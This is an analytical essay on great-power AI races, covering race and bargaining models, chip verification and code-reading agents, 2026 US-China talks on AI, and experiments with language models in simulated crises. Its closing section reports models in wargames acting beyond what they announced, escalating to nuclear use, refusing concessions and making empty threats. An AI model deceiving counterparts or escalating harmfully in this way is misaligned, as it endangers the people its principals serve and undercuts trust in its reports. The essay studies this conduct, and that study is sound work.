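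The right model depends on what the powers are racing for. A government can shorten the testing of a new drone one week at a time, which resembles the original model. Letting a machine launch nuclear weapons is a single large step that rivals could agree not to take.

### The case against racing

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. According to Roussel and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman see the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because it raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control of AI so much that rational states should prefer mutual restraint.

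Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. They cut the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers. Alignment would address only one of the five catastrophic risks they list. The others are misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, accumulating disruptions that end in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Many of the remedies are political and take time, however good the AI is.

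They also cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring a decisive strategic advantage. AI at level 30 might overpower a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Spies could also keep the gap small by stealing the leader's models. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, whose top level would keep out the best-equipped states.

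A state now gets 3 against a restrained rival whether it races or not, but against a racing rival it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is still never the worse choice in this table, so the argument needs more support. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research, and argue that one state's restraint makes its rival more likely to hold back too. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

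Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race: the state that starts the race may lose it, the race may cause a war, and everyone may lose control of AI. The first two remain when AI is aligned. Rivals can count missiles, but AI is much harder to measure, so they may disagree about who is ahead. A secret cyberattack could also weaken one side without its knowledge, so both could enter a war expecting to win.

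Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American sources created almost all of the story about a Chinese bid for dominance. Even Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China. If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, an American sprint to superintelligence could cause China to start racing.

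### The case for seeking a lead

A government that finds this persuasive may still want a lead, because it cannot count on its rivals to agree. In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Bauschard quotes, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warns that Chinese projects could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones, even if those projects avoided the alignment risks. This argument applies fully to a world of aligned AI, where a state that held back alone would depend on the goodwill of a rival whose systems carried out every order.

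A lead can also allow the leader to be more cautious. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could give up part of its lead to work on safety when necessary. The original race model supports this, since a leader's safety level rises with its lead. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard may also give up if it is too far behind to have a real chance of winning.

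Sarah Kreps argues in a chapter of a collection that faster development of advanced AI could make relations between rivals more stable. One possible reason is that AI could reduce the misperceptions and emotional judgements that help cause wars.

Aschenbrenner proposed that Washington use its strength to negotiate an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would not start a preventive war, and would either accept American terms or be disarmed with tolerable losses. They also doubt that Washington would spend its lead on safety, and warn that a monopoly could help a dictator at home. Bauschard asks what kind of lead matters, because a higher benchmark score does not give a country working weapons. Citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, Bauschard adds that China might move against Taiwan or attack American interests if it thought American companies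 were close to a lasting advantage.

The main weakness in the case for a lead is that a real laggard can sabotage the leader or go to war, while one in the race models can only cut corners or accept defeat. A lead large enough to make a laggard stop competing may also make it fear for its survival. With aligned AI, the leader would have less need to use its lead for safety work, and its rivals would have more reason to fear how it might use that lead. The case is therefore stronger for a state that wants enough AI to defend itself than for one that wants to be far ahead of everyone.

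### How planning a pivotal act makes the race worse

Rivals have most to fear from a leader that intends to shut them down. Critch argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that planning such a “pivotal act” does harm long before anyone carries it out. A laboratory with this plan must hire people who will accept hostility towards the rest of the world. Outsiders become reluctant to cooperate with it, and its own staff start to distrust colleagues who have doubts. If it ever becomes able to carry out the plan, it will be under pressure to act before competitors can defend themselves.

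Employees also change jobs, so the plan is unlikely to stay secret. Other laboratories then race to keep some control over the future, and they may fear for their physical safety. In the original race model, the plan raises enmity. With two teams, µ = 2 and full information, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk of disaster from 23 to 42 per cent. States would react even more strongly because, as Christiano argued, they would correctly see such a plan as a threat to their existence.

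Critch thinks that humanity should have tools for destroying dangerous hardware in an emergency, but that AI laboratories should not be the ones planning to build them. A laboratory could instead show influential outsiders what its systems can do and help them write regulations. One reader replied that this is no help to someone who cannot persuade the United Nations to care, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The objection has some merit, because people usually propose a pivotal act when they have lost hope in governments. But the reader did not answer Critch's point that the plan itself makes rivals more dangerous. Aligned AI would make the plan more frightening to rivals, who could no longer hope that the laboratory's system would refuse or fail to obey.

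### The attempts to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, but only by as much as the American lead over Chinese projects. Similarly, the leader in the original race model is only as cautious as its lead allows.

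According to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the September call, but President Trump did not. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and note that the administration has cited the risk of losing ground to competitors as a reason to avoid regulation. The US and Chinese governments did agree in September to hold talks on AI.

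Amodei went further on 30 November, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and its delay did not bind other companies.

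The episode fits the models' prediction that a competitor acting alone will give up little, but which game the companies are playing is less clear. Leaders who support a joint slowdown while continuing to compete may be in an assurance game, waiting for a reason to trust one another. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would also support a joint slowdown, since each would be better off if everyone slowed down.

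A binding rule would test their intentions better than a public statement. Amodei has proposed legislation that could require frontier laboratories to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a rule would put each American company at less of a disadvantage than delaying alone, because its domestic competitors would have to wait too. It would not bind China. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic's own delay was also a response to worries about alignment and security, and a power that already trusted its AI to obey would have less reason to accept a delay.

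## Why rational powers fight, and whether AI could bind them to peace

A power that is losing an arms race may decide to fight while it still can. But war destroys part of what both sides want, so it is not obvious why two well-informed governments would choose it over a deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this the central puzzle about war. Whatever the outcome of a war, both sides would have done better to agree to it at the start and avoid the destruction. To explain a war, we therefore have to identify what stopped them from agreeing.

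Suppose two powers, A and B, both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 0.6 chance of winning all of it, B has a 0.4 chance, and each side suffers losses worth 10. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than war, because it leaves B with more than 30.

Fearon calls these splits the *bargaining range*. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. A's strength affects where the range lies but not whether it exists. This undermines the common idea that states fight because they expect to profit, since A expects a profit of 50 from war here and should still prefer a deal that gives it 60.

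The result assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling. A ruler who preferred an even chance of everything or nothing to a guaranteed half might choose war, and Fearon names Hitler as a possible example. It also treats each state as a single person, although leaders often order wars that mostly harm soldiers and citizens. Automated armies could reduce the harm to everyone on the winning side. If the harm to each power fell from 10 to 2, the range would shrink from 50–70 to 58–62.

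Fearon gives three reasons rational powers could still fail to agree on a deal within the range: they may have secrets they can't credibly share, they may be unable to trust each other to keep it, or the prize may be impossible to divide.

### Secrets and bluffs

If A puts its own chance of winning at 80 per cent, it will want at least 70. If B puts its own chance at 50 per cent, it will want at least 40, which leaves A at most 60, so no deal satisfies both. With these losses from war, no deal is possible whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120 per cent.

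Rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so one of them must know something that the other does not. They could share what they know, but each gains by exaggerating. Suppose A doesn't know how bad a war would be for B. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the harm to B would be 30, in which case B would let A have up to 90. Otherwise the harm would be only 10, and B would fight if A asked for more than 70. If A asks for 70, it will certainly get it. If it asks for 90, it has a 60 per cent chance of getting 90 and a 40 per cent chance of a war worth 50 to it, an average of 74. A therefore asks for 90 and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war. B could say that it would fight, but it would say this in either case, so A would learn nothing. Fearon proved, in a model of this kind, that talk alone leaves the risk of war unchanged. To be believed, B may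 have to do something that makes war more likely.

A state also loses some secret advantages by proving it has them. If A is confident because it has found a flaw in B's air defences, showing B the flaw lets B repair it. AI may make this more common, since a system that finds software flaws gives its principal many advantages that last only while they stay hidden. A state can also bluff about its AI, because rivals find it hard to judge from outside the data centres. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, describes a similar bluff the Soviet Union is said to have used at military parades, where the same aircraft circled round out of sight and flew past again to make the fleet look larger.

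Better forecasting could remove some of the disagreement. Fearon suspects that governments often disagree because war is too complicated to work out, not because they hold different secrets. If secrets about strength were a major factor, leaders would lower their estimate of winning when an opponent stood firm, and Fearon knew of no clear case of this. Two good AI advisers who studied the same facts might therefore agree where two general staffs would not. But in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that a government cannot test a forecast of a war that has never happened, so it will struggle to tell a good forecast from a misleading one. Karl Mueller observes in the same collection that major wars have often resulted from bad decisions by clever leaders with reasonably good information, and he doubts that AI will solve this.

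Powers will also use AI to deceive one another. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND Corporation report, advises the American military to look for ways to use AI in deception. A forecaster that reads thousands of signals is hard to fool completely, but a deceiver may only need to plant enough false ones to make its forecasts uncertain. On balance, AI seems likely to reduce disagreement about how a war between known forces would go, but to increase disagreement about what forces each side has.

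### Promises that a stronger power would break

Two powers can agree about their strength and still fight if the balance is about to change. Suppose A's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.6 to 0.9. War will then be worth 80 to A, so A will accept no less than 80, and B will get at most 20. War now is worth 30 to B, so B prefers it to the peace it expects later. A would promise to take only 60, which both would prefer to a war today. But once A is stronger, it will want to renegotiate, and nobody can make it keep its word. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a party cannot bind itself to a promise it will later want to break.

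According to Fearon, a declining power attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it fears that the rising power will invade. German leaders in 1914 watched Russia's army grow and expected a stronger Russia to press harder in the Balkans, where it could endanger Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. A Russian promise to hold back was not worth proposing because it would clearly have been unenforceable. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk war.

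A sudden change is much more dangerous than a slow one. Suppose the prize is an income of 100 a year, each power values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, and a war costs each side a one-off 10. The income is worth 1,000 in total if it continues forever, so fighting now is worth 400 − 10 = 390 to B. The table shows the most A can offer B to stay at peace this year, which is all of this year's income plus what B could get by fighting next year.

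| A's chance of winning next year | B's value for war next year | Best peace A can offer B now | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 100 + 0.9 × 90 = 181 | War |
| 0.63 | 360 | 100 + 0.9 × 360 = 424 | Peace |

If A's chance of winning rose by three points a year, it would still reach 0.9 after ten years, but A could pay B each year not to attack. If it jumped to 0.9 in a single year, no payment A could make that year would be large enough. Whether a rising power can buy off its rival therefore depends on whether AI improves gradually or in jumps.

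An advantage in striking first creates a related problem, because neither side can promise not to use it. Suppose war costs each side 10, and A wins 65 per cent of the time if it attacks first and 55 per cent if B does. A will then accept no less than 55 to stay at peace, and B will concede no more than 65, so the range of peaceful splits is half what it would be if neither side gained by striking first. If A's chances were instead 75 and 45 per cent, A would need at least 65 and B would concede only 55, so no peaceful split would be safe from a surprise attack. Fearon thinks that such extreme cases are rare and that a first-strike advantage usually makes other causes of war worse.

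A rising power can sometimes solve the problem by giving away part of its new strength. European states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, a practice known as *compensation*. If A shares its new AI so that its chance of winning stays at 0.6, it can get up to 70 in peace, compared with 50 if B attacks. Strength is hard to hand over when it comes in large pieces. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more, and a bloody war followed. Computing power comes in much smaller pieces, so A could transfer chips a thousand at a time and stop if B misused them. But sharing AI models would increase the number of actors who could cause a catastrophe, and B might use the models to overtake A.

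### Could one power outgrow the rest?

AI-driven growth could produce the kind of leap that makes preventive war tempting. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if its development continues without an agreed slowdown. Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that because growth could keep accelerating, a leading country might outgrow all the others combined without attacking anyone.

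If two economies double every four years and one is two years ahead, the leader will always be about 1.4 times as large. But if the first doubling takes four years, the next two years, the next one year, and so on, the gap widens. After seven years and three doublings, the leader is 2.8 times as large as its rival. Nine months later it is almost nine times as large. Shortages of land, energy or minerals would eventually slow the leader down, but perhaps not before the gap had become enormous.

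*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that a country which alone developed superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and lists outgrowing the rest of the world as one route. Two other contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, expect the major powers to reach each milestone too close together for the leader to reshape the world. Fearon adds that even a brilliant weapon design takes time to pass through factories, budgets, training and thousands of small decisions.

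In Fearon's model, growth causes preventive war only if it improves the growing power's chance of winning. It may barely improve that chance against a nuclear state, for the reasons Fearon gives about submarines and hidden missiles. A much richer power could still gain an advantage in smaller disputes, such as over marginal territory. States without nuclear weapons would have more to fear, but they are also the least able to start a preventive war against a major power.

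*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, develops a framework of the conditions that make a preventive attack more likely. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the framework to three scenarios. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that an attack is more likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than when it is trying to prevent one.

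The bargaining model suggests one reason for this. Suppose A alone has the technology and would win a war 90 per cent of the time, but its chance will fall to 60 per cent once B catches up. War now is worth 80 to A, and the later peace at most 70, so A has a motive to attack while it is still strong enough to be likely to win. A laggard that attacks a leader also has a motive, but it lacks that strength. In a multipolar world the first monopoly has already ended, but the same temptation could return whenever one power has a new weapon that the others are about to copy.

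Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would attack to stop a rival's AI, for several reasons. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine a government starting a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Some analysts already discuss such attacks. The think tank CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*, a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI approaches. Jacob Stokes of CNAS has argued that if China came close to AGI first, the American government should consider extreme measures, including preventive strikes on data centres. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though as part of a war that had already begun.

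If disbelief helps to keep the peace, educating governments about AI could be dangerous. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, drew from the RAND study the dilemma that experts can either tell policymakers how much powerful AI may change the world, or keep quiet and hope that it brings stability when it arrives. Mueller's milder advice is that a country leading the race should avoid overselling what AGI could do for its armed forces, especially if its rival is already anxious. But companies that need investors have strong reasons to oversell AGI.

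### Prizes that seem impossible to share

World leadership looks like something only one power can have. Fearon doubts that truly indivisible prizes cause many wars, because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share construction contracts among families without fighting.

A and B could draw lots for an indivisible prize, with a 60 per cent chance for A. Before the draw, the lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, and both prefer it to war. But if B loses the draw, it gets nothing by accepting the result and 30 on average by fighting. The lottery works only if someone can make the loser accept it. Powell (2006) argues on such grounds that the problem of indivisible prizes is another form of the commitment problem.

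AI could make some prizes easier to divide. Two states cannot both be the only one with a superintelligent system, but they could own one together, each with a veto over certain uses and a share of what it produces. Abundance would also help if the powers mainly wanted wealth, but much less if they wanted to rank above each other, because only one can rank first however rich they all become.

### Checking chips and models

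For any of these deals, each side has to be able to detect cheating before the cheater becomes too strong to punish. Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, the SS-20, which a 1987 treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it did not. No instrument can yet verify compliance in this way for AI, and methods for examining the inside of a neural network do not yet give conclusive evidence that all experts would accept. Nuclear limits have also weakened, since the New START treaty, which capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

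Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart, so watching from a distance reveals little. AI also runs through the whole economy, so close inspection would expose trade secrets and military weaknesses. They propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognisable, for instance by using distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep their access to markets. The markings would help honest members reassure one another, but a cheat could leave them off, so the cartel would still need a way to find unmarked systems.

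Counting computing power is more promising, because a chip can do only so many calculations per second and few factories make the best ones. Miles Brundage suggests that a country could account for how it uses nearly all its chips and keep the remainder, its "dark compute", below an agreed limit. If a country with a million chips accounts for 97 per cent of them, 30,000 are left unaccounted for. A banned training run that needs 100,000 chips for three months would take ten months on those 30,000, and rivals would have that long to notice and respond. If better methods cut the computing needed to a tenth, rivals would have only one month.

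Chip counts reveal much less about finished models, which their owners can copy and run on scattered machines. Brundage considers verification feasible for the most advanced systems but not for the many smaller ones. Solving alignment might provide some better tools, because developers would presumably have learned to check what a system is trying to do. But a rival would need to make the same check without learning the system's secrets. The rival would also need to know what orders the system will receive after the inspectors leave, since an obedient system that is peaceful during inspection will still attack later if its principal tells it to.

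### Treaties that enforce themselves

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests two ways to make promises more believable. The first is reliable lie detection for the leaders who sign a treaty. This would catch a leader of A who already planned to cheat, but a sincere leader could still change their mind once A was stronger, and so could a successor. The second is to build AI that refuses to help its own country overpower others. Such a system would not be intent-aligned, because it would disobey its principal. B would also have to make sure that A had kept no obedient copy.

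A could instead give B the means to punish it. Mueller considers whether the United States could deliberately leave its AI infrastructure open to attack to reassure China, but sees two obstacles. The infrastructure is large and full of spare capacity, and private companies own it. Such an arrangement would resemble Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, except that the stronger power would choose to be vulnerable.

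The rivals might also jointly design an AI system to enforce their agreement. They could give it control over something they both need, such as the factories that make the best chips, and instruct it to penalise any power that demanded more than its agreed share. In the shifting-power example, A gains 20 by raising its demand from 60 to 80, so a penalty of 25 would be enough to make A keep its promise. B could then accept 40 and would have no reason to attack.

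Both powers would have to be sure that the other's engineers had not hidden a back door in the enforcer, that neither power could rewrite the enforcer's instructions alone, and that A could not seize the factories by force once it was stronger. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because an enforcer that can restrain the strongest power is already something like a singleton. The best time to build such an enforcer would be while the powers are roughly equal and none knows which will pull ahead, since each might then want protection in case it falls behind.

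### Agents that read each other's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how players could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without an outside enforcer. Each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move, and each program can read the other's code before it decides. A set of programs is a *program equilibrium* if no player can gain by submitting a different program.

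The simplest example is a program that restrains itself if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two players who both submit this program get 3 each. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the switcher gets at most 2. Neither can gain by switching, even though the game is played only once. The agents do not have to care about each other. Two perfectly loyal systems would defect if they had to choose without seeing each other's code, but they can restrain themselves if each can see that the other will do so only in return.

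The rule is fragile. If one programmer adds a blank space or writes the same rule in different words, the programs no longer match and both defect. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so being able to read code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Later programs respond to the other program's behaviour instead of its wording. Caspar Oesterheld described one in 2019 that restrains itself with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until the 5 per cent chance ends the chain, after about 20 steps on average, and both restrain themselves. A program that always defects gets 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.1 against it, less than the 3 it would get by restraining itself. The two programs no longer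 have to match, but each must still be able to run the other accurately.

Rival powers would find this difficult. A power could show its rival one program and run another. Reading the code of a large neural network does not reveal how it will behave, and letting a rival simulate it would help the rival find its weaknesses. Principals must also be unable to step in after the programs have read each other, because a principal who can still order an attack has not committed to peace. They would therefore have to give up some of the control that alignment was supposed to provide.

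### Racing to be bound first

Powers can use binding promises as threats. In the earlier example, where the prize is 100 and war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, the two might normally settle on 60 for A. A could irrevocably instruct its system to fight unless it gets 65. If B learns of this in time, it does best to accept 35. B could instead move first and bind itself to give A no more than 55. If both bind themselves before hearing from each other, they fight.

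| | B waits | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 60, 40 | 55, 45 |
| **A binds itself** | 65, 35 | 50, 30 |

Each power gains by binding itself if it thinks the other is less than 50 per cent likely to do the same. In the equilibrium where both are equally likely to do it, each binds itself half the time and war follows a quarter of the time. Greedier demands make war more likely. If each power demanded all but one point of the bargaining range, so that A got 69 if it bound itself first and 51 if the other power did, each would bind itself 90 per cent of the time and war would follow 81 per cent of the time.

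Daniel Kokotajlo named this the *commitment races* problem in 2019. Each side wants to bind itself as early as possible, perhaps before it has thought carefully about what to demand. It may also prefer not to find out what its rival has done, because a system known to give in to threats it hears about invites more of them. Human governments bind themselves slowly, through treaties, laws and troop movements, which leaves time to notice that their commitments will conflict. AI systems that could prove their commitments to each other might bind themselves in seconds. The technology that would let A promise B a fair peace could also make A's threats more effective.

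Conditional promises are safer. A could bind itself to accept 60 if B does the same, and refuse to reward any threat that B made earlier. The two sides must still agree that 60 is fair, so the problem of choosing among equilibria remains.

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the idea of a *safe Pareto improvement*, which avoids part of that disagreement. (A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off.) The principals change their systems' instructions so that each principal does at least as well as before, however the systems would have settled the original dispute. For example, A and B could let their systems bargain and make threats exactly as before, but settle any clash with a lottery instead of a war. The lottery would give A a 0.6 chance of winning the whole prize and B a 0.4 chance. A clash would then be worth 60 to A and 40 to B instead of 50 and 30. If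 the systems clashed a quarter of the time, each principal would gain 2.5 on average, and if they never clashed, neither would lose anything.

This is safe only if the systems keep acting as though each side would lose 10 in a clash. Otherwise B's system would see that clashes had become harmless and stop giving way, and A might average 60 instead of 65. A programmer might be able to make an AI system act this way, whereas a human general could hardly forget that the war was not real. Safe Pareto improvements therefore make failed bargaining less destructive, but they still require trust or enforcement, because each power would have to verify that the other's system really had these instructions, and the loser of the lottery would have to hand over the prize.

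### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

American and Chinese negotiators were still working on much simpler measures in late 2026. On 24 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. Xi publicly called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs (*‘Under human control’*, The Business Times, 2026). The summit produced no binding agreement on AI (*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, Mills, 2026). On 26 September both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News) described no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups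 could help keep disputes from escalating.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Just before the meeting, Washington had tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China.

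The following day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a further understanding on CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes it as covering all military decisions that use AI. But Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) also quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which could leave smaller actions to machines. A week later neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

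Each government can check some of this. It will know whether anyone answers the incident channel, and it can compare what it hears there with its own evidence about an intrusion. It has no comparable way to check that humans are making the other side's military decisions. The other side could keep an officer in the process who approves every AI recommendation within two seconds, or it could remove that officer overnight with a software update.

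The incident channel could reduce the danger from private information, since a government that quickly learns an attack was an accident has less reason to retaliate. None of the announced measures deals with the commitment problem, because they don't limit chips or models or give either side a new way to punish a broken promise. The American chip restrictions affect the balance of power, but they could make Beijing's commitment problem worse. If China's leaders expect the restrictions to steadily weaken their country, they are in B's position, comparing a conflict now with the terms they would have to accept later.

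## How present AI systems behave when set against one another

Researchers have begun to test how AI systems act for rival sides by casting language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as heads of state, fishermen or negotiators. These experiments can show what a model does when its instructions leave a choice open, and how much its behavior changes when someone tells it to win. Because today's models do not reliably follow instructions, the results cannot establish how a world of aligned systems would turn out.

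### Simulated crises

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight American and Chinese models 151 expert-written scenarios about nuclear policy. They made 9,514 prompts by varying the country being advised and some of the wording. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

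The same models often declined to join arms-control agreements. GLM and Gemini declined about 70 per cent of the time, and ERNIE, the most cooperative, about 40 per cent. But the models could only choose to cooperate or not. In a small sample where they could reject both options, they did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. That is a sensible policy in an assurance game, where restraint benefits one side only if the other side shows it too.

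These were single questions, with no opponent to respond. *AI Arms and Influence* (Kenneth Payne, 2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in games where two models each led a fictional nuclear power. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

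Tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times a rule that simulated accidents escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 actions. Threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level moves.

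The models also misled each other. Gemini did what it had announced only about half the time, while the other two did so nearly three quarters of the time. Claude did what it had announced in 84 per cent of its low-level moves, but at the middle levels of escalation 70 per cent of its actions went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when it faced a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent of the time.

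GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a difference between models cannot fully explain why nuclear use was rare in one and almost universal in the other. Part of the gap comes from comparing a rate per decision with a rate per game. An average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 decisions. Even a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use at each decision, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found for any model, would lead to nuclear use in about 45 per cent of such games if the decisions were independent.

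The rules of the game probably explain much of the rest. In Payne's simulation, territory generally moved towards whichever side had escalated further that turn, and a large enough lead in territory ended the game. In some scenarios, the aggressor was also told that its opportunity might not come again. A player trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate and little reason to concede.

A smaller test supports the same conclusion. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states and let them set their own aims. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The researchers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times. Their players also described moves freely instead of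 choosing from a menu, so League and Dawson do not know which difference from Payne's design mattered. Still, an ambitious principal would give just such an order, and a more obedient system would try harder to carry it out.

The wording of a prompt can also change how often models escalate. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, played out a dispute between allies over Greenland. All eight escalated more often when the prompt primed them for coercion, while an appeal to norms strongly reduced escalation.

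In the best-known earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented countries. All five models escalated. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz note that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation.

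Newer models have also escalated in simulated crises, but the other studies have not found the near-universal nuclear use seen in Payne's games. *Age of LLM* (2026) provides some further evidence that models are reluctant to concede. It tested 15 models in a one-on-one strategy game and found almost no graceful concessions at the end of a match. Late in the game, 28 per cent of the messages from losing models contained threats that the sender could not carry out.

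It is harder to say whether people would do better. According to Payne, a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave human players the same choices as the models. League and Dawson point out that wargames give human players a strong bias towards action that real leaders do not have, so human wargames are an imperfect standard.

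### Shared dangers and shared resources

Rival powers also face dangers they can only avoid together. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models in 3,950 games that simulate such a danger. In each game, six players start with 40 units each and can pay into a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe may destroy all their savings.

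If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 and keeps 20. If nobody pays and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, each keeps 36 on average, so paying is a waste. If the risk is 90 per cent, each keeps only 4 on average, so the group does much better by reaching the target.

The models barely responded to this difference. Four of the five paid roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and four of the five paid even when there was no risk. Several correctly identified, in separate questions, which choice had the higher average payoff, but kept paying the same amount. When the researchers told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, most paid less at zero risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna then paid little when the risk was low and its full share when the risk was high.

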